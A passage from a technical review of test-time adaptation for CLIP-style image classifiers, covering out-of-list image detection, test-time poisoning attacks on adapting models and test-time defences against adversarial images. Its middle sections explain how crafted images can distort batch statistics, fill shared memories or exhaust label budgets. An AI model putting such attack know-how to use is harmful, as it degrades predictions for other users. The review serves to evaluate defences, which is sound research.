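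In the encoder's last normalisation layer, out-of-list images often had gradients about ten times as large as those of listed images. At first the threshold stopped nearly all of them, but the few that passed strongly affected the shared weights. The scores then became less reliable, and more out-of-list images passed. By the end, the model had become confident about the out-of-list house numbers, so their gradients were small and it could hardly tell them from listed images.

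Batch size affects how fast this happens. When Tent updated the model after every image, it reached 91.84% on a clean CIFAR-10 stream, compared with 77.96% for frozen CLIP with a threshold. But on mixed streams it rejected only 7.46% of the out-of-list images, a weakness that a test on clean data alone would have missed.

This explanation doesn't fit TPT, which resets after every image. TPT's losses were on the listed images, and on all 11 datasets it rejected slightly more out-of-list images than frozen CLIP did. Cao and colleagues nevertheless blame the losses on out-of-list images that pass the threshold. Despite the reset, all images share a threshold that depends on recent scores. TPT raises the scores of the images it adapts to, which probably raises the threshold and excludes more listed images.

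### AdaND trains a detector beside the frozen classifier

Cao and colleagues conclude that the part of the system that adapts should not be the part that classifies. Their adaptive noise detector, AdaND, leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a single linear layer on its image embeddings. The layer has two outputs, "listed" and "out-of-list", and with embeddings of 512 numbers it needs only about a thousand parameters. For each image, AdaND does the following:

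1. Compute the embedding with frozen CLIP, and use CLIP's score and threshold to label the image "listed" or "out-of-list".
2. Add the embedding and this label to a queue. After every 128 entries, train the detector on the queue and empty it.
3. After every eighth test image, add an image of random Gaussian noise to the queue, labelled "out-of-list".
4. Accept or reject the test image. CLIP's own score decides during the first ten training steps, and the detector decides after that, with a threshold recomputed by the same rule.
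5. If the image passes, output frozen CLIP's prediction.

The paper's pseudo-code switches to the detector after ten images instead of ten training steps. If implemented as written, the switch would happen before the detector had any training.

A detector trained on CLIP's decisions can do better than CLIP, probably because the detector uses the whole embedding of each image, while CLIP's score reduces it to one number. For example, if CLIP rejects nine images of house numbers and accepts a tenth because it vaguely resembles a ship, the detector can learn that all ten look alike.

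When half of the images in the stream belonged to none of the listed classes, AdaND raised the harmonic mean of $\text{Acc}_S$ (accuracy on listed images) and $\text{Acc}_N$ (accuracy on unlisted images) on every dataset, by between 5.2 points on food and 13.6 on bird species. On ImageNet, $\text{Acc}_S$ rose from 53.38% to 62.24% and $\text{Acc}_N$ from 82.38% to 88.67%. AdaND doesn't change the classifier, so it cannot correct images that CLIP misclassifies. Its whole gain on listed images comes from no longer rejecting images that CLIP would have classified correctly, so its accuracy on them cannot exceed plain CLIP's.

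However, the detector can choose images for another method to learn from. On CIFAR-10, adding Tent to AdaND raised $\text{Acc}_S$ from 89.32% to 93.61% but lowered $\text{Acc}_N$ from 97.79% to 94.30%, so their harmonic mean rose only slightly.

The injected noise is meant for clean streams. Images without content form the low-scoring group that the threshold rule is designed to separate, so the rule is less likely to split the listed images. On clean ImageNet, the detector reached only 37.54% without injected noise, ten points below frozen CLIP with a threshold. Adding the noise raised this to 63.96%, which is still below plain CLIP, so an operator who is certain that the stream is clean would do better without a detector. On mixed CIFAR-100 streams, the noise lowered the harmonic mean from 73.23% to 70.19%.

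AdaND took 0.127 seconds per image, slightly longer than frozen CLIP (0.113 seconds) and less than half as long as TPT (0.322 seconds).

### Where the detector fails

The detector depends on CLIP's decisions being mostly right. With CIFAR-100 as the listed dataset and scenes from Places as the out-of-list images, CLIP's threshold rejected only 64.52% of the scenes. AdaND rejected 44.21%, and its harmonic mean was slightly below frozen CLIP's. Training the detector on its own decisions is riskier. This helped on most datasets, but on ImageNet errors accumulated and the harmonic mean fell from 73.09% to 41.34%.

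The benchmark also favours this kind of detector because each stream takes its out-of-list images from a single source. The detector can succeed by learning what house numbers or textures look like. Images from a real camera would include bicycles, deer, prams and plastic bags, which have less in common. Cao and colleagues also tested ImageNet with NINCO, which other researchers built to correct flaws in earlier tests of this type. Without injected noise, AdaND reached 61.12% there and frozen CLIP reached 59.97%. This gain of 1.15 points is much smaller than the 8.3 points on the four usual sources.

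### ROSITA learns from the images it rejects

Sreenivas and Biswas (2024), in *Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models*, keep adapting the image encoder and try to make the updates safe. Their method, ROSITA, processes one image at a time and updates the normalisation layers without resetting them. It scores each image by its highest cosine similarity to any class description. In the example above, this score separates the bicycle (0.23) from the motorcycle (0.31), although their softmax probabilities were the same.

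ROSITA finds its threshold by the same variance rule as AdaND, but it learns only from accepted images that score above the accepted average and rejected images that score below the rejected average. Suppose the threshold is 0.24 and the average score is 0.28 for accepted images and 0.20 for rejected ones. ROSITA then learns from images that score above 0.28 or below 0.20. It assigns a class to an image that scores 0.25 but does not learn from it.

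Two memories hold the embeddings of these clear cases. For a clearly rejected image with embedding $z$, ROSITA retrieves the $K = 5$ nearest embeddings from the rejected memory, $Q_u$, and the five nearest from the accepted memory, $Q_d$, and minimises

$$L_U = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z^+ \in Q_u} \log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z^+/\tau)}{\sum_{z^- \in Q_d}\exp(z \cdot z^-/\tau)}$$

where all embeddings have length one and $\tau$ is a temperature. The numerator pulls the image towards other rejected images, and the denominator pushes it away from accepted ones, most strongly from those it resembles most. For a clearly accepted image, the memories swap roles, and only neighbours with the same predicted class attract it. ROSITA also trains on the image's pseudo-label.

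The loss on rejected images, $L_U$, is essential. With ImageNet-R as the listed dataset and handwritten digits mixed in, frozen CLIP had a harmonic mean of 71.50%. Training on pseudo-labels alone lowered it to 64.32%, while training with $L_U$ alone raised it to 80.82%. The full method reached 83.53%.

Digits are easy to separate from photographs, however. When the out-of-list images added to CIFAR-10-C were digits, ROSITA raised the harmonic mean from 75.57% to 84.17%. When they were everyday objects from CIFAR-100-C, with the same kind of corruption, ROSITA scored 69.56%, frozen CLIP 68.89% and TDA 70.13%. Sreenivas and Biswas also report the share of out-of-list images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the listed ones. ROSITA reduced this share from 85% to 8% for the digits, but only from 68% to 63% for the everyday objects.

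Their test of the learning rule gives some evidence on the threshold trade-off. With digits as the out-of-list images, learning from every image, including those near the threshold, was slightly better on CIFAR-10-C (84.99% against 84.17%) and on VisDA, another dataset with few classes. It was worse on ImageNet-C (44.05% against 48.53%). Learning from images near the threshold apparently helps when the model already classifies most of them correctly and hurts when it often confuses the classes.

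### CLIPTTA adds a loss for separating the scores

*CLIPTTA* (Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the entropy loss with one that imitates CLIP's original training. It pairs each test image with the description of its predicted class, then minimises the entropy of each image's match to all the descriptions in the batch. The description of a frequently predicted class appears many times in the batch. If every image gets the same class, all the descriptions are identical and the gradient is zero, so the loss stops changing the model as the model approaches collapse.

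For streams with out-of-list images, CLIPTTA gives each image a weight $w_i = 1/(1+e^{-(s_i-\alpha)})$, where $s_i$ is its highest class probability and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the method learns along with the model. It adds the loss

$$L_{\text{OCE}} = -\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-w_i)s_i}{\sum_i (1-w_i)}\right)^2$$

which is lowest when likely listed and likely out-of-list images have very different average scores. The weights are gentle. With $\alpha = 0.5$, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give weights of 0.60 and 0.40, so every image counts in both averages. The filter that decides which images to adapt to is stricter and keeps only those with a weight above 0.5.

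Lafon and colleagues added 128 scenes from Places to every batch of 128 ImageNet images. They measured accuracy on all the ImageNet images, without rejecting any, so their accuracy figures are not comparable with $\text{Acc}_S$. Their method raised accuracy from 66.7% for frozen CLIP to 67.6%. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the ImageNet images, the share of scenes wrongly accepted fell from 43.8% to 9.7%. On the corrupted versions of both datasets, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 39.0% and the share of scenes wrongly accepted fell from 89.2% to 43.2%.

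In the ImageNet test by Lafon and colleagues, Tent's accuracy fell to 12.4%, whereas it stayed above 50% on the same pair of datasets in the study by Cao and colleagues. This is probably because Lafon and colleagues ran Tent without a filter and took ten steps per batch. Their comparison with SoTTA is also less informative than it looks, because they set SoTTA's confidence threshold to $1/C$. The highest of $C$ probabilities is never below $1/C$, so the threshold excludes nothing.

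They also varied the weight of $L_{\text{OCE}}$, again on ImageNet with Places:

| Weight of $L_{\text{OCE}}$ | Accuracy on listed images (%) | Scenes accepted when 95% of listed images pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 67.6 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 66.4 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 56.6 | 2.3 |

Raising the weight to about 1 improves detection without lowering accuracy. Beyond that, the encoder gets better at separating images of the listed classes from scenes, but worse at separating the listed classes from each other. AdaND avoids this tradeoff because its detector has its own parameters, but it gives up the 14 points that CLIPTTA gained on corrupted images by changing the encoder.

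## What can an attacker do by placing crafted images in the stream?

A frozen model's prediction depends only on the image and on weights that users can't change, so a manipulated image can spoil only its own prediction. An adapting model learns from everything its users send, so one person's upload can change the answer another person gets. Images of bicycles and house numbers do this by accident, while in test-time poisoning an attacker does it on purpose to spoil predictions for ordinary, unaltered images.

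### How one image reaches another's prediction

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, describe two routes of attack. One is batch normalisation, because when a method recomputes the means and standard deviations from the incoming batch, each image affects how the model processes the others.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 190 ordinary images, and ten crafted images in the same batch each have a value of 10. The batch mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.39. An ordinary image with a value of 2 is then normalised to 0.63 instead of 2. A network has many such features in many layers, so the attacker can look for a combination of shifts that moves a prediction in a chosen direction.

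The other way to attack is through the parameter updates. A gradient step on a batch that contains crafted images changes weights that the model also uses for later images. A single step is small, so this attack is usually slower, but the damage lasts beyond the batch and doesn't depend on batch normalisation.

Methods with a memory add a further route, because a stored feature, gradient or label can affect any later image that resembles it.

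### Three kinds of attacker

How dangerous these attacks are depends on what the attacker can see. Wu and colleagues assume a powerful attacker, such as an insider who knows the current weights and can view the other images in the batch. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an outsider who knows which adaptation method is running and has images similar to the training data, but can't see the weights or the outputs. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker between these two, an ordinary user of a service built on a public model.

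| | Wu and colleagues | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights known | current | none | original only |
| Sees the model's answers to own images | can compute them | no | yes, with probabilities |
| Sees other users' images | yes | no | no |
| Share of crafted images | mostly 2.5–20% of a batch | from ten images in total, or 10% | 50% by default, also 10% and 20% |
| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 levels | any in the main tests, 8 in a stricter one | 32 | about 77 |
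| Aim | one chosen image, or general damage | general damage | general damage |

No attacker in the table is the weakest in every row. The attacker in Su and colleagues' paper has the least convenient access to other people's data, but by default it can supply half the stream and alter its images heavily.

### Attacks within a batch

Wu and colleagues used batches of 200 images with corruptions of medium severity. In each trial, they picked an ordinary image and a wrong class at random, and counted a success only if the model assigned the image to that class. The table shows the success rates for recomputed statistics alone, for Tent, and for ETA, which is EATA's sample selection without its anti-forgetting penalty.

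| Dataset | Crafted images per batch | Statistics only (%) | Tent (%) | ETA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9 | 23.2 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8 | 83.9 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8 | 75.7 | 41.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

On ImageNet-C, an attacker who crafted 10 of 200 images could control Tent's prediction for a chosen image almost every time. An attacker aiming for general damage could use 20 crafted images to raise Tent's error on the ordinary images from 45.5% to 75.0%.

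A targeted attack can also be hard to notice. With 40 crafted images on CIFAR-10-C, Wu and colleagues kept the success rate above 75% while accuracy on the other images fell by only about two points. On ImageNet-C, 32 crafted images gave a success rate near 100% even though the changes to them were almost invisible, at most eight brightness levels.

The obvious defence is to stop recomputing the statistics, but this wiped out the benefit of adaptation on all three corruption benchmarks. Wu and colleagues therefore mixed the two sources:

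$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t$$

where $\mu_s$ is the mean from training and $\mu_t$ the mean of the test batch, and the variance gets the same treatment. They found that $\tau = 0.6$ preserved most of the accuracy. Because the attack distorted mainly the last layers, they also used only the training statistics there. Against 20 crafted images on ImageNet-C, the two measures lowered the success rate by about 50 points at almost no cost in accuracy. Against 40, they lowered it by only about 20.

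Starting from an adversarially trained model, one trained on manipulated images, also helped. It cut the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points with eight crafted images, but with 32, the attack still succeeded in more than 70% of trials.

*MedBN* (2024) replaces the usual batch statistics with ones based on the median. In the example with ten crafted images, the batch median moves only to about 0.07 if the feature is normally distributed, and it would stay there even if the crafted values were 1,000 instead of 10. The paper reports that adding this normalisation to existing methods improves them significantly, and that the combination with SoTTA is the most robust on all its benchmarks. The median no longer gives this protection once crafted images make up half the batch.

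### Attacks through the updates

Cong and colleagues show that poisoning can work without batch statistics. One of their targets was a version of test-time training (TTT) that used rotation recognition as its auxiliary task and group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Ten crafted images reduced its accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. When crafted images made up a tenth of the data, accuracy fell by 6.13 points, so crafted images can do much more harm when they arrive together than when they are spread among ordinary images. These figures probably overstate the danger for methods that adjust only scales and shifts, such as Tent, because TTT changes far more parameters.

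They also attacked DUA, which keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics. The attacker needed no model, because images with added random noise were enough to disrupt the average. Noise from a faulty camera could presumably disrupt it too.

The paper contradicts itself about defences. Its introduction describes all four that it tested, including adversarial training, as ineffective, but its conclusion says adversarial training gives some protection while reducing accuracy.

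Su and colleagues argue that earlier work exaggerated the risk. An attacker who can see everyone's images can tailor the crafted ones to the current batch, and the resulting damage may come from distorted statistics that don't carry over to the next batch. Their own tests put crafted images in separate batches between the ordinary ones, so the attack can only do harm through changes the model retains. They also criticise Cong and colleagues for poisoning the model before adaptation starts, which is only partly fair because that study also mixed crafted and benign images.

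The table gives the error on ordinary CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity when half the images in the stream are crafted. The unadapted model's error was 43.8%. CoTTA and ROID are adaptation methods that average weights. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing teacher, and ROID continually blends its weights with the original ones.

| Method | No attack (%) | Earlier attack by Wu and colleagues, restricted (%) | Uncertain crafted images (%) | Confident crafted images (%) |
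|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

Without access to other users' images, the earlier attack did little harm to any method except Tent, which supports the argument that attackers without this access pose little threat. But the attacks that Su and colleagues designed for this setting raised Tent's error far above that of the unadapted model, and EATA's error slightly above it. The argument holds for CoTTA and ROID, and to a lesser extent for SAR.

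A poisoned Tent can still do better than no adaptation. On ImageNet-C, the worst of the attacks raised Tent's error from 63.5% to 78.0%, but the unadapted ResNet-50 had an error of 82.1% at the same severity.

Half the stream is a lot for one attacker to supply to a busy service. When the attacker supplied a tenth, the stronger of the two attacks on each method raised error from 20.7% to 39.2% for Tent, from 18.0% to 22.2% for EATA and from 19.0% to 19.9% for SAR. The "realistic" attacker has realistic knowledge and timing, but does much less harm to the better methods, EATA and SAR, when its share of the stream is also realistic.

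Keeping the current weights secret offers limited protection if the service returns class probabilities, because the attacker can use them to maintain an approximate copy of the model. When Su and colleagues used such a copy to craft images with confident predictions, EATA's error rose to 45.2%, compared with 52.3% when they used the actual weights and only 23.3% when they used the original model alone. An operator might therefore get some protection by returning class names without probabilities, but the study didn't test this, and even images crafted on the original model badly harmed Tent.

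### What carries over to CLIP

All these experiments attack conventional classifiers. Attacks through batch statistics should also be possible against CLIP's ResNet encoders whenever a method recomputes those statistics. They are not possible against CLIP's vision transformers, because layer normalisation treats each image separately, so defences like *MedBN* don't apply there.

An attacker can still affect predictions through the updates, because the scales, shifts and prompts are shared. Wu and colleagues note that an attack on a model without batch normalisation has to take the updates into account, but all the models in their experiments had batch normalisation. An attacker could also easily obtain the starting weights, as Su and colleagues name CLIP as an example of a public model whose original weights anyone can download.

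A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none on poisoning the prompts or memories of a CLIP-type model during adaptation. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) covers poisoning during CLIP's pre-training instead. The closest evidence comes from accidental failures. Misclassified views made TPT collapse without resets, and images of house numbers ruined Tent's ability to reject similar images. Crafted images could presumably do the same damage in smaller numbers, but how much smaller is unknown.

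### Confidence filters under attack

Filters are the selection rule with the most direct evidence. Su and colleagues started from plain entropy minimisation and added protections one at a time, again with half of the CIFAR-10-C stream crafted:

| Protection | Error with confident crafted images (%) | Error with uncertain crafted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Entropy threshold | 46.2 | 35.9 |
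| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaged teacher | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| Random restoration of weights alone | 29.7 | 50.7 |

The threshold was $0.05 \ln C$, an eighth of EATA's. With ten classes and only two of them plausible, an image passes only if its leading class has a probability of at least roughly 97.5%. The filter prevented most of the harm from crafted images that left the model uncertain. The model still did worse than it would have without adaptation when the images were crafted to produce confident wrong answers, because a filter that selects for confidence admits them.

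EATA's redundancy test could catch an attack that pushes all predictions towards one class, because the predictions for those images would soon resemble the running average. Su and colleagues spread their confident attack images across the classes, which damaged EATA more than the uncertain images did.

Augmentation made the largest difference once the threshold was in place. The model has to give consistent predictions for an image and its altered copies, and Su and colleagues suggest that the alterations push crafted images in a less harmful direction. The protection here therefore comes mostly from how the model learns from an image after the filter admits it.

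A filter is also vulnerable with batch normalisation, because an image it excludes from the gradient has already passed through the network and affected the batch statistics. This explains why 20 crafted images defeated ETA on ImageNet-C. With five, ETA did much better than Tent, but the filter may not be the reason. The attack by Wu and colleagues assumes that the model's weights hardly change during a batch, and when they raised Tent's learning rate fivefold, the attack's success rate with five images fell from 75.7% to 52.0%. ETA gives confident images more weight, which could have a similar effect by making its updates larger.

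### Resets

An episodic method that processes one image at a time is protected by design from every attack described here, provided that it computes its statistics only from that image and its views. Wu and colleagues exclude such methods from their study for this reason. TPT and ZERO with a vision transformer are methods of this kind.

Resetting the weights is not enough to stop an attacker if images still share statistics. Recomputing the statistics for each batch was the most vulnerable option in nearly all the tests by Wu and colleagues, even though it leaves no changed weights behind.

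Partial resets help less. Randomly restoring 1% of the weights to their original values lowered the error under both attacks (last row of the table above), but gave no further improvement when added to the combination of threshold, augmentation and teacher. SAR's reset may catch a collapse, but an attack that causes errors while keeping average entropy in its usual range would not trigger it.

### Memories and support sets

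The evidence on memories is only indirect. SoTTA's good result with median statistics, for example, doesn't isolate the memory's contribution. The discussion below is inference from how the methods work.

Balancing a memory by predicted class limits how much of the memory many similar images can fill. It also gives rare classes a larger share than they have in the stream, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose NOTE's memory of 64 images covers ten classes, two of which never occur among the ordinary images. Crafted images that the model assigns to those two classes could eventually fill about 13 places, or 20% of the memory, even if they made up 1% of the stream.

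TDA is more exposed in one respect, because it has no rule for removing old images. It keeps the three most confident images per class, so three crafted images with almost no entropy could hold all of a class's places for the rest of the stream. They would displace genuine examples and raise the score of the wrong class for images that resemble them. With $\lambda = 5$ and a similarity of 0.9, three such images together add $1.8a$ to that score, where $a$ is the weight of TDA's memory. The scores of images unlike the crafted ones would hardly change. *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes DMN, another method for CLIP-type models with a dynamic memory of test images, which might be vulnerable in the same way. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that users can poison an image generator's shared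 cache through ordinary requests.

Ramen keeps a crafted image's gradient in memory after the weights are reset, and uses it again whenever a similar image arrives. Retrieval by similarity should keep the harm local, so that crafted sketches mainly affect other sketches. But this helps an attacker who wants to harm one kind of image, because Ramen retrieves the crafted samples when it adapts to images of that kind.

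Ramen also adds up the retrieved gradients without limiting their size. A gradient ten times the usual size counts as much as ten ordinary gradients with the same weight, and Cao and colleagues found that gradient sizes differed by about that factor between listed and out-of-list images. SignSGD then limits the size of the update but not its direction. Capping each gradient before the sum, or taking a median across the support set, would be natural defences to test.

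### Label queries

A human annotator offers protection that the other rules lack. If somebody alters a photograph of a fox so that CLIP predicts "cat", the annotator will still see a fox. But the annotator sees only the images that the method sends, and it never sends a crafted image that CLIP classifies confidently. These studies include no experiments on the security of label queries either, so this assessment is also inferred from how the method works.

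ACTOR's weak point is its label budget, which an attacker can use up early with images whose predictions are uncertain. These images would have to differ from one another, because ACTOR reuses existing labels for close copies.

TAPS spreads its queries over the stream, but its threshold depends on the entropies of all the images so far. Suppose the ordinary images have a mean entropy of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a threshold of 1.72. If crafted images with an entropy of 4 make up 5% of the stream, the mean rises to 1.06, the standard deviation to 0.83, and the threshold to 2.42. If the ordinary entropies are normally distributed, only about one ordinary image in 800 exceeds this new threshold. Almost all the labels then go to the attacker's images, while the method stays close to its intended query rate, so monitoring that rate would not reveal the attack.

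Correct labels can also do harm. The altered fox has the right label, but its embedding may lie among the cats. ACTOR's agreement test prevents one misplaced fox from causing a cat to be misclassified as a fox. But an attacker who uses up the budget also switches ACTOR to its looser rule, under which a single label can be enough to cause that error. Limiting how many labels each user's images can trigger would make this harder, as long as the attacker can't open many accounts.

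## Can adaptation protect CLIP from adversarial images?

Unlike poisoning, which harms other people's predictions, the more familiar attack alters an image to spoil the prediction for that same image. CLIP has almost no resistance to it. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) changed each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 levels, and the average accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 model across ten datasets fell from 58.9% to 0.0%. Retraining CLIP to resist such changes takes a lot of computation and usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, so several groups have tried to correct the predictions at test time instead.

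### How a small change moves the embedding

CLIP's usual input has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. To make the model call a fox a cat, an attacker computes how the gap $g = z \cdot (t_{\text{cat}} - t_{\text{fox}})$ responds to each number $x_i$, and changes every number slightly in the direction that favours "cat". With a limit of $\epsilon$ per number, the gap grows by roughly

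$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Each change has a tiny effect, but the effects add up. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 1/255$, an average derivative of only 0.000085 increases the gap by 0.05. If the fox image starts with similarities of 0.26 to "fox" and 0.24 to "cat", the gap goes from −0.02 to +0.03, and the probability of "cat" rises from 12% to 95%. Random noise of the same size does far less because its effects mostly cancel.

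The estimate is only accurate for small steps, so the standard attack, PGD (projected gradient descent), repeats it over many small steps and trims the total change to the limit after each one. PGD-100 at 4/255, for example, takes 100 steps and may change each value by up to four levels. Robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked images, and clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered ones.

In the example, the attack lowers the entropy from 0.37 to 0.19 nats, so the wrong prediction passes a confidence filter more easily than the right one did. Entropy minimisation then makes "cat" even more likely.

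Augmented views can help defend against the attack, because cropping and resizing disturb a perturbation that the attacker fitted to one exact arrangement of pixels. In *TTP*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) averaged the predictions over augmented views, which raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 0.0% to 34.3% on eight datasets under PGD-100 at 4/255. But clean accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, and a useful defence has to keep most of the robustness gain without that loss.

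### R-TPT stops forcing the views to agree

R-TPT (2025), from Sheng and colleagues, modifies TPT, which tunes the prompt to reduce the entropy of the views' average prediction. That loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} H\big(p^{(i)}\big) + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(i)} \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

The left-hand sum is the average entropy of the separate views. The right-hand sum uses KL divergence to measure how far the views are from their average, and is zero only if they all agree. According to Li and colleagues, R-TPT decomposes the entropy objective and adapts the prompt with the pointwise loss, which is the left-hand sum.

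An invented example shows why this can matter. Suppose the whole attacked image gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, while two crops each give "fox" 0.70. Because of the one overconfident view, the average is 0.53 for "cat" and 0.47 for "fox", so TPT's step pushes towards "cat". The pointwise loss instead pushes each view towards its own leading class. With two classes, the strength of each push is $d\,p_0p_1$, where $d$ is the gap between the two scores and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the class probabilities. This gives 0.08 towards "cat" for the whole image and 0.18 towards "fox" for each crop. If the prompt affects all three views equally, the combined step is towards "fox".

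This works only if the attack fails on enough crops. If the model leans towards "cat" on all three views, the pointwise loss reinforces the mistake, just as TPT's loss does.

R-TPT also makes its final prediction differently. TPT classifies the original image, which the attacker has optimised against, while R-TPT combines the views and gives more weight to those it rates as reliable.

In tests by Li and colleagues, R-TPT reached a robust accuracy of 35.3% with ViT-B/32, only one point above plain averaging. But it avoided nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy that averaging caused, scoring 57.3% on clean images. With ViT-B/16, R-TPT was also clearly better in robust accuracy, at 39.9% compared with 31.8% for averaging.

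The computation time is less certain. Kim and Um measured 6.73 seconds per image for R-TPT with ViT-B/32, but the ImageNet run by Jiang and colleagues works out to only 0.48 seconds per image, even with the more demanding ViT-B/16.

### TAPT and TAME use stored statistics

TAPT (2025) adjusts prompts in both the image and the text encoder. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, extend it and explain the shared mechanism. Both methods keep the most confident views and minimise the entropy of their average, as TPT does. They add a loss that compares the views' features with reference statistics computed in advance on ImageNet:

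$$L_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \mu_l - \mu_l^{\text{ref}}\rVert_1 + \lVert \sigma_l^2 - \sigma_l^{2,\text{ref}}\rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the mean and variance of the features in layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. One set of references is computed with prompts trained on adversarial images, and the other with prompts trained on clean images. TAME weights both sets equally by default.

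TAPT adapts a single set of prompts, while TAME has five sets and uses a small network to set the mix for each image. TAME makes 256 views of the image, keeps a tenth of them, takes one gradient step and then resets.

The table gives the average robust accuracy of ViT-B/16 on 11 datasets, under attacks limited to 1/255. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is generally harder to resist than PGD.

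| Method | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| TAME's starting prompts, not adapted | 25.7 | 10.8 |
| TAPT | 48.1 | 53.8 |
| R-TPT | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| TAME | 51.6 | 54.1 |

TAME's clean accuracy was 63.4%, and adaptation added 0.171 seconds per image. Under a PGD attack at 4/255, its robust accuracy fell to 18.3%. Using four gradient steps instead of one raised this to 28.8%.

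Nearly all of TAME's gain comes from the reference statistics. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 28.0% without adaptation, 30.46% with the entropy loss alone, 57.63% with the alignment loss alone, and 61.70% with both. (The ablation lists 25.31% for no adaptation, which seems to belong to ViT-B/32.) ImageNet is also the most favourable dataset for this test, since it supplied both the reference statistics and the training images for the prompts.

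The reset is essential. Resetting after every 32 images instead of every image raised TAME's robust accuracy on ImageNet by about one point, but with no resets it fell to 0.14%, and TAPT's fell to 0.48%. Without resets, a stream of attacked images can therefore make a defence collapse, much as ordinary TPT did on ImageNet-A.

### Counterattack

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, leave the model alone and alter the image again. Their method, test-time counterattack (TTC), starts from an observation about how attacked images respond to random noise $n$. They measure the relative movement of the image encoder's output $f$:

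$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x+n) - f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

With weak noise, attacked images moved unusually little, which Xing and colleagues call "false stability". They say this happens because PGD has already moved the image along the directions the encoder is most sensitive to, and random noise has only a tiny component along those directions. With stronger noise, attacked images moved disproportionately far.

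TTC processes an image as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to four levels per value and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, take a few gradient steps that move the embedding as far as possible from where it started, again within four levels.
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, with more weight on later ones, and classify the result.

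The objective contains no class information, so nothing guarantees that the embedding moves back towards "fox". The support for TTC is mainly experimental. On 16 datasets, two counterattack steps raised robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.51% to 59.75%. Kim and Um measured TTC at 0.08 seconds per image, compared with 0.06 for plain CLIP.

At an attack strength of 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five steps and reached a robust accuracy of 20.63%. Clean accuracy fell to 55.99% on average, and from 59.69% to 34.00% on ImageNet. This makes the number of steps hard to choose, because an operator doesn't know in advance how strong an attack will be. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 in the 1/255 setting involved a similar compromise, increasing robust accuracy to 44.52% but reducing clean accuracy to 47.75%.

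### Padding as a test for tampering

Li and colleagues' method, test-time padding (TTP), also checks the image before deciding what to do. It adds a 32-pixel border and compares the image's embeddings with and without the border. If their cosine similarity is above 0.8, the method accepts CLIP's ordinary prediction. With a plain black or white border, this check was right for more than 98% of images across the eight datasets. These tests all used an attack strength of 4/255, and a weaker attack might shift the embedding less and escape detection.

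TTP treats a large movement as a sign of attack, while TTC treats a small one as the sign. The two observations are compatible because TTP's wide border disturbs the image much more than TTC's faint noise. Still, they show that a detector depends on exactly how it disturbs the image. Li and colleagues found that TTC's threshold of 0.2 worked poorly on several datasets and encoders.

If an image fails the check, TTP makes augmented views, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts the pixel values of their borders by one gradient step to reduce the average entropy. It then averages the predictions, weighting view $i$ in proportion to $\exp(\alpha_i - \beta_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ is its similarity to the padded image and $\beta_i$ its similarity to the original attacked one. These weights differ only slightly in practice. For example, a view with $\alpha_i - \beta_i = 0.3$ gets only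 22% more weight than a view with $\alpha_i - \beta_i = 0.1$.

The table shows the averages on eight datasets under PGD-100 at 4/255:

| Encoder | CLIP, clean (%) | R-TPT, clean (%) | R-TPT, robust (%) | TTP, clean (%) | TTP, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 35.3 | 57.1 | 39.7 |
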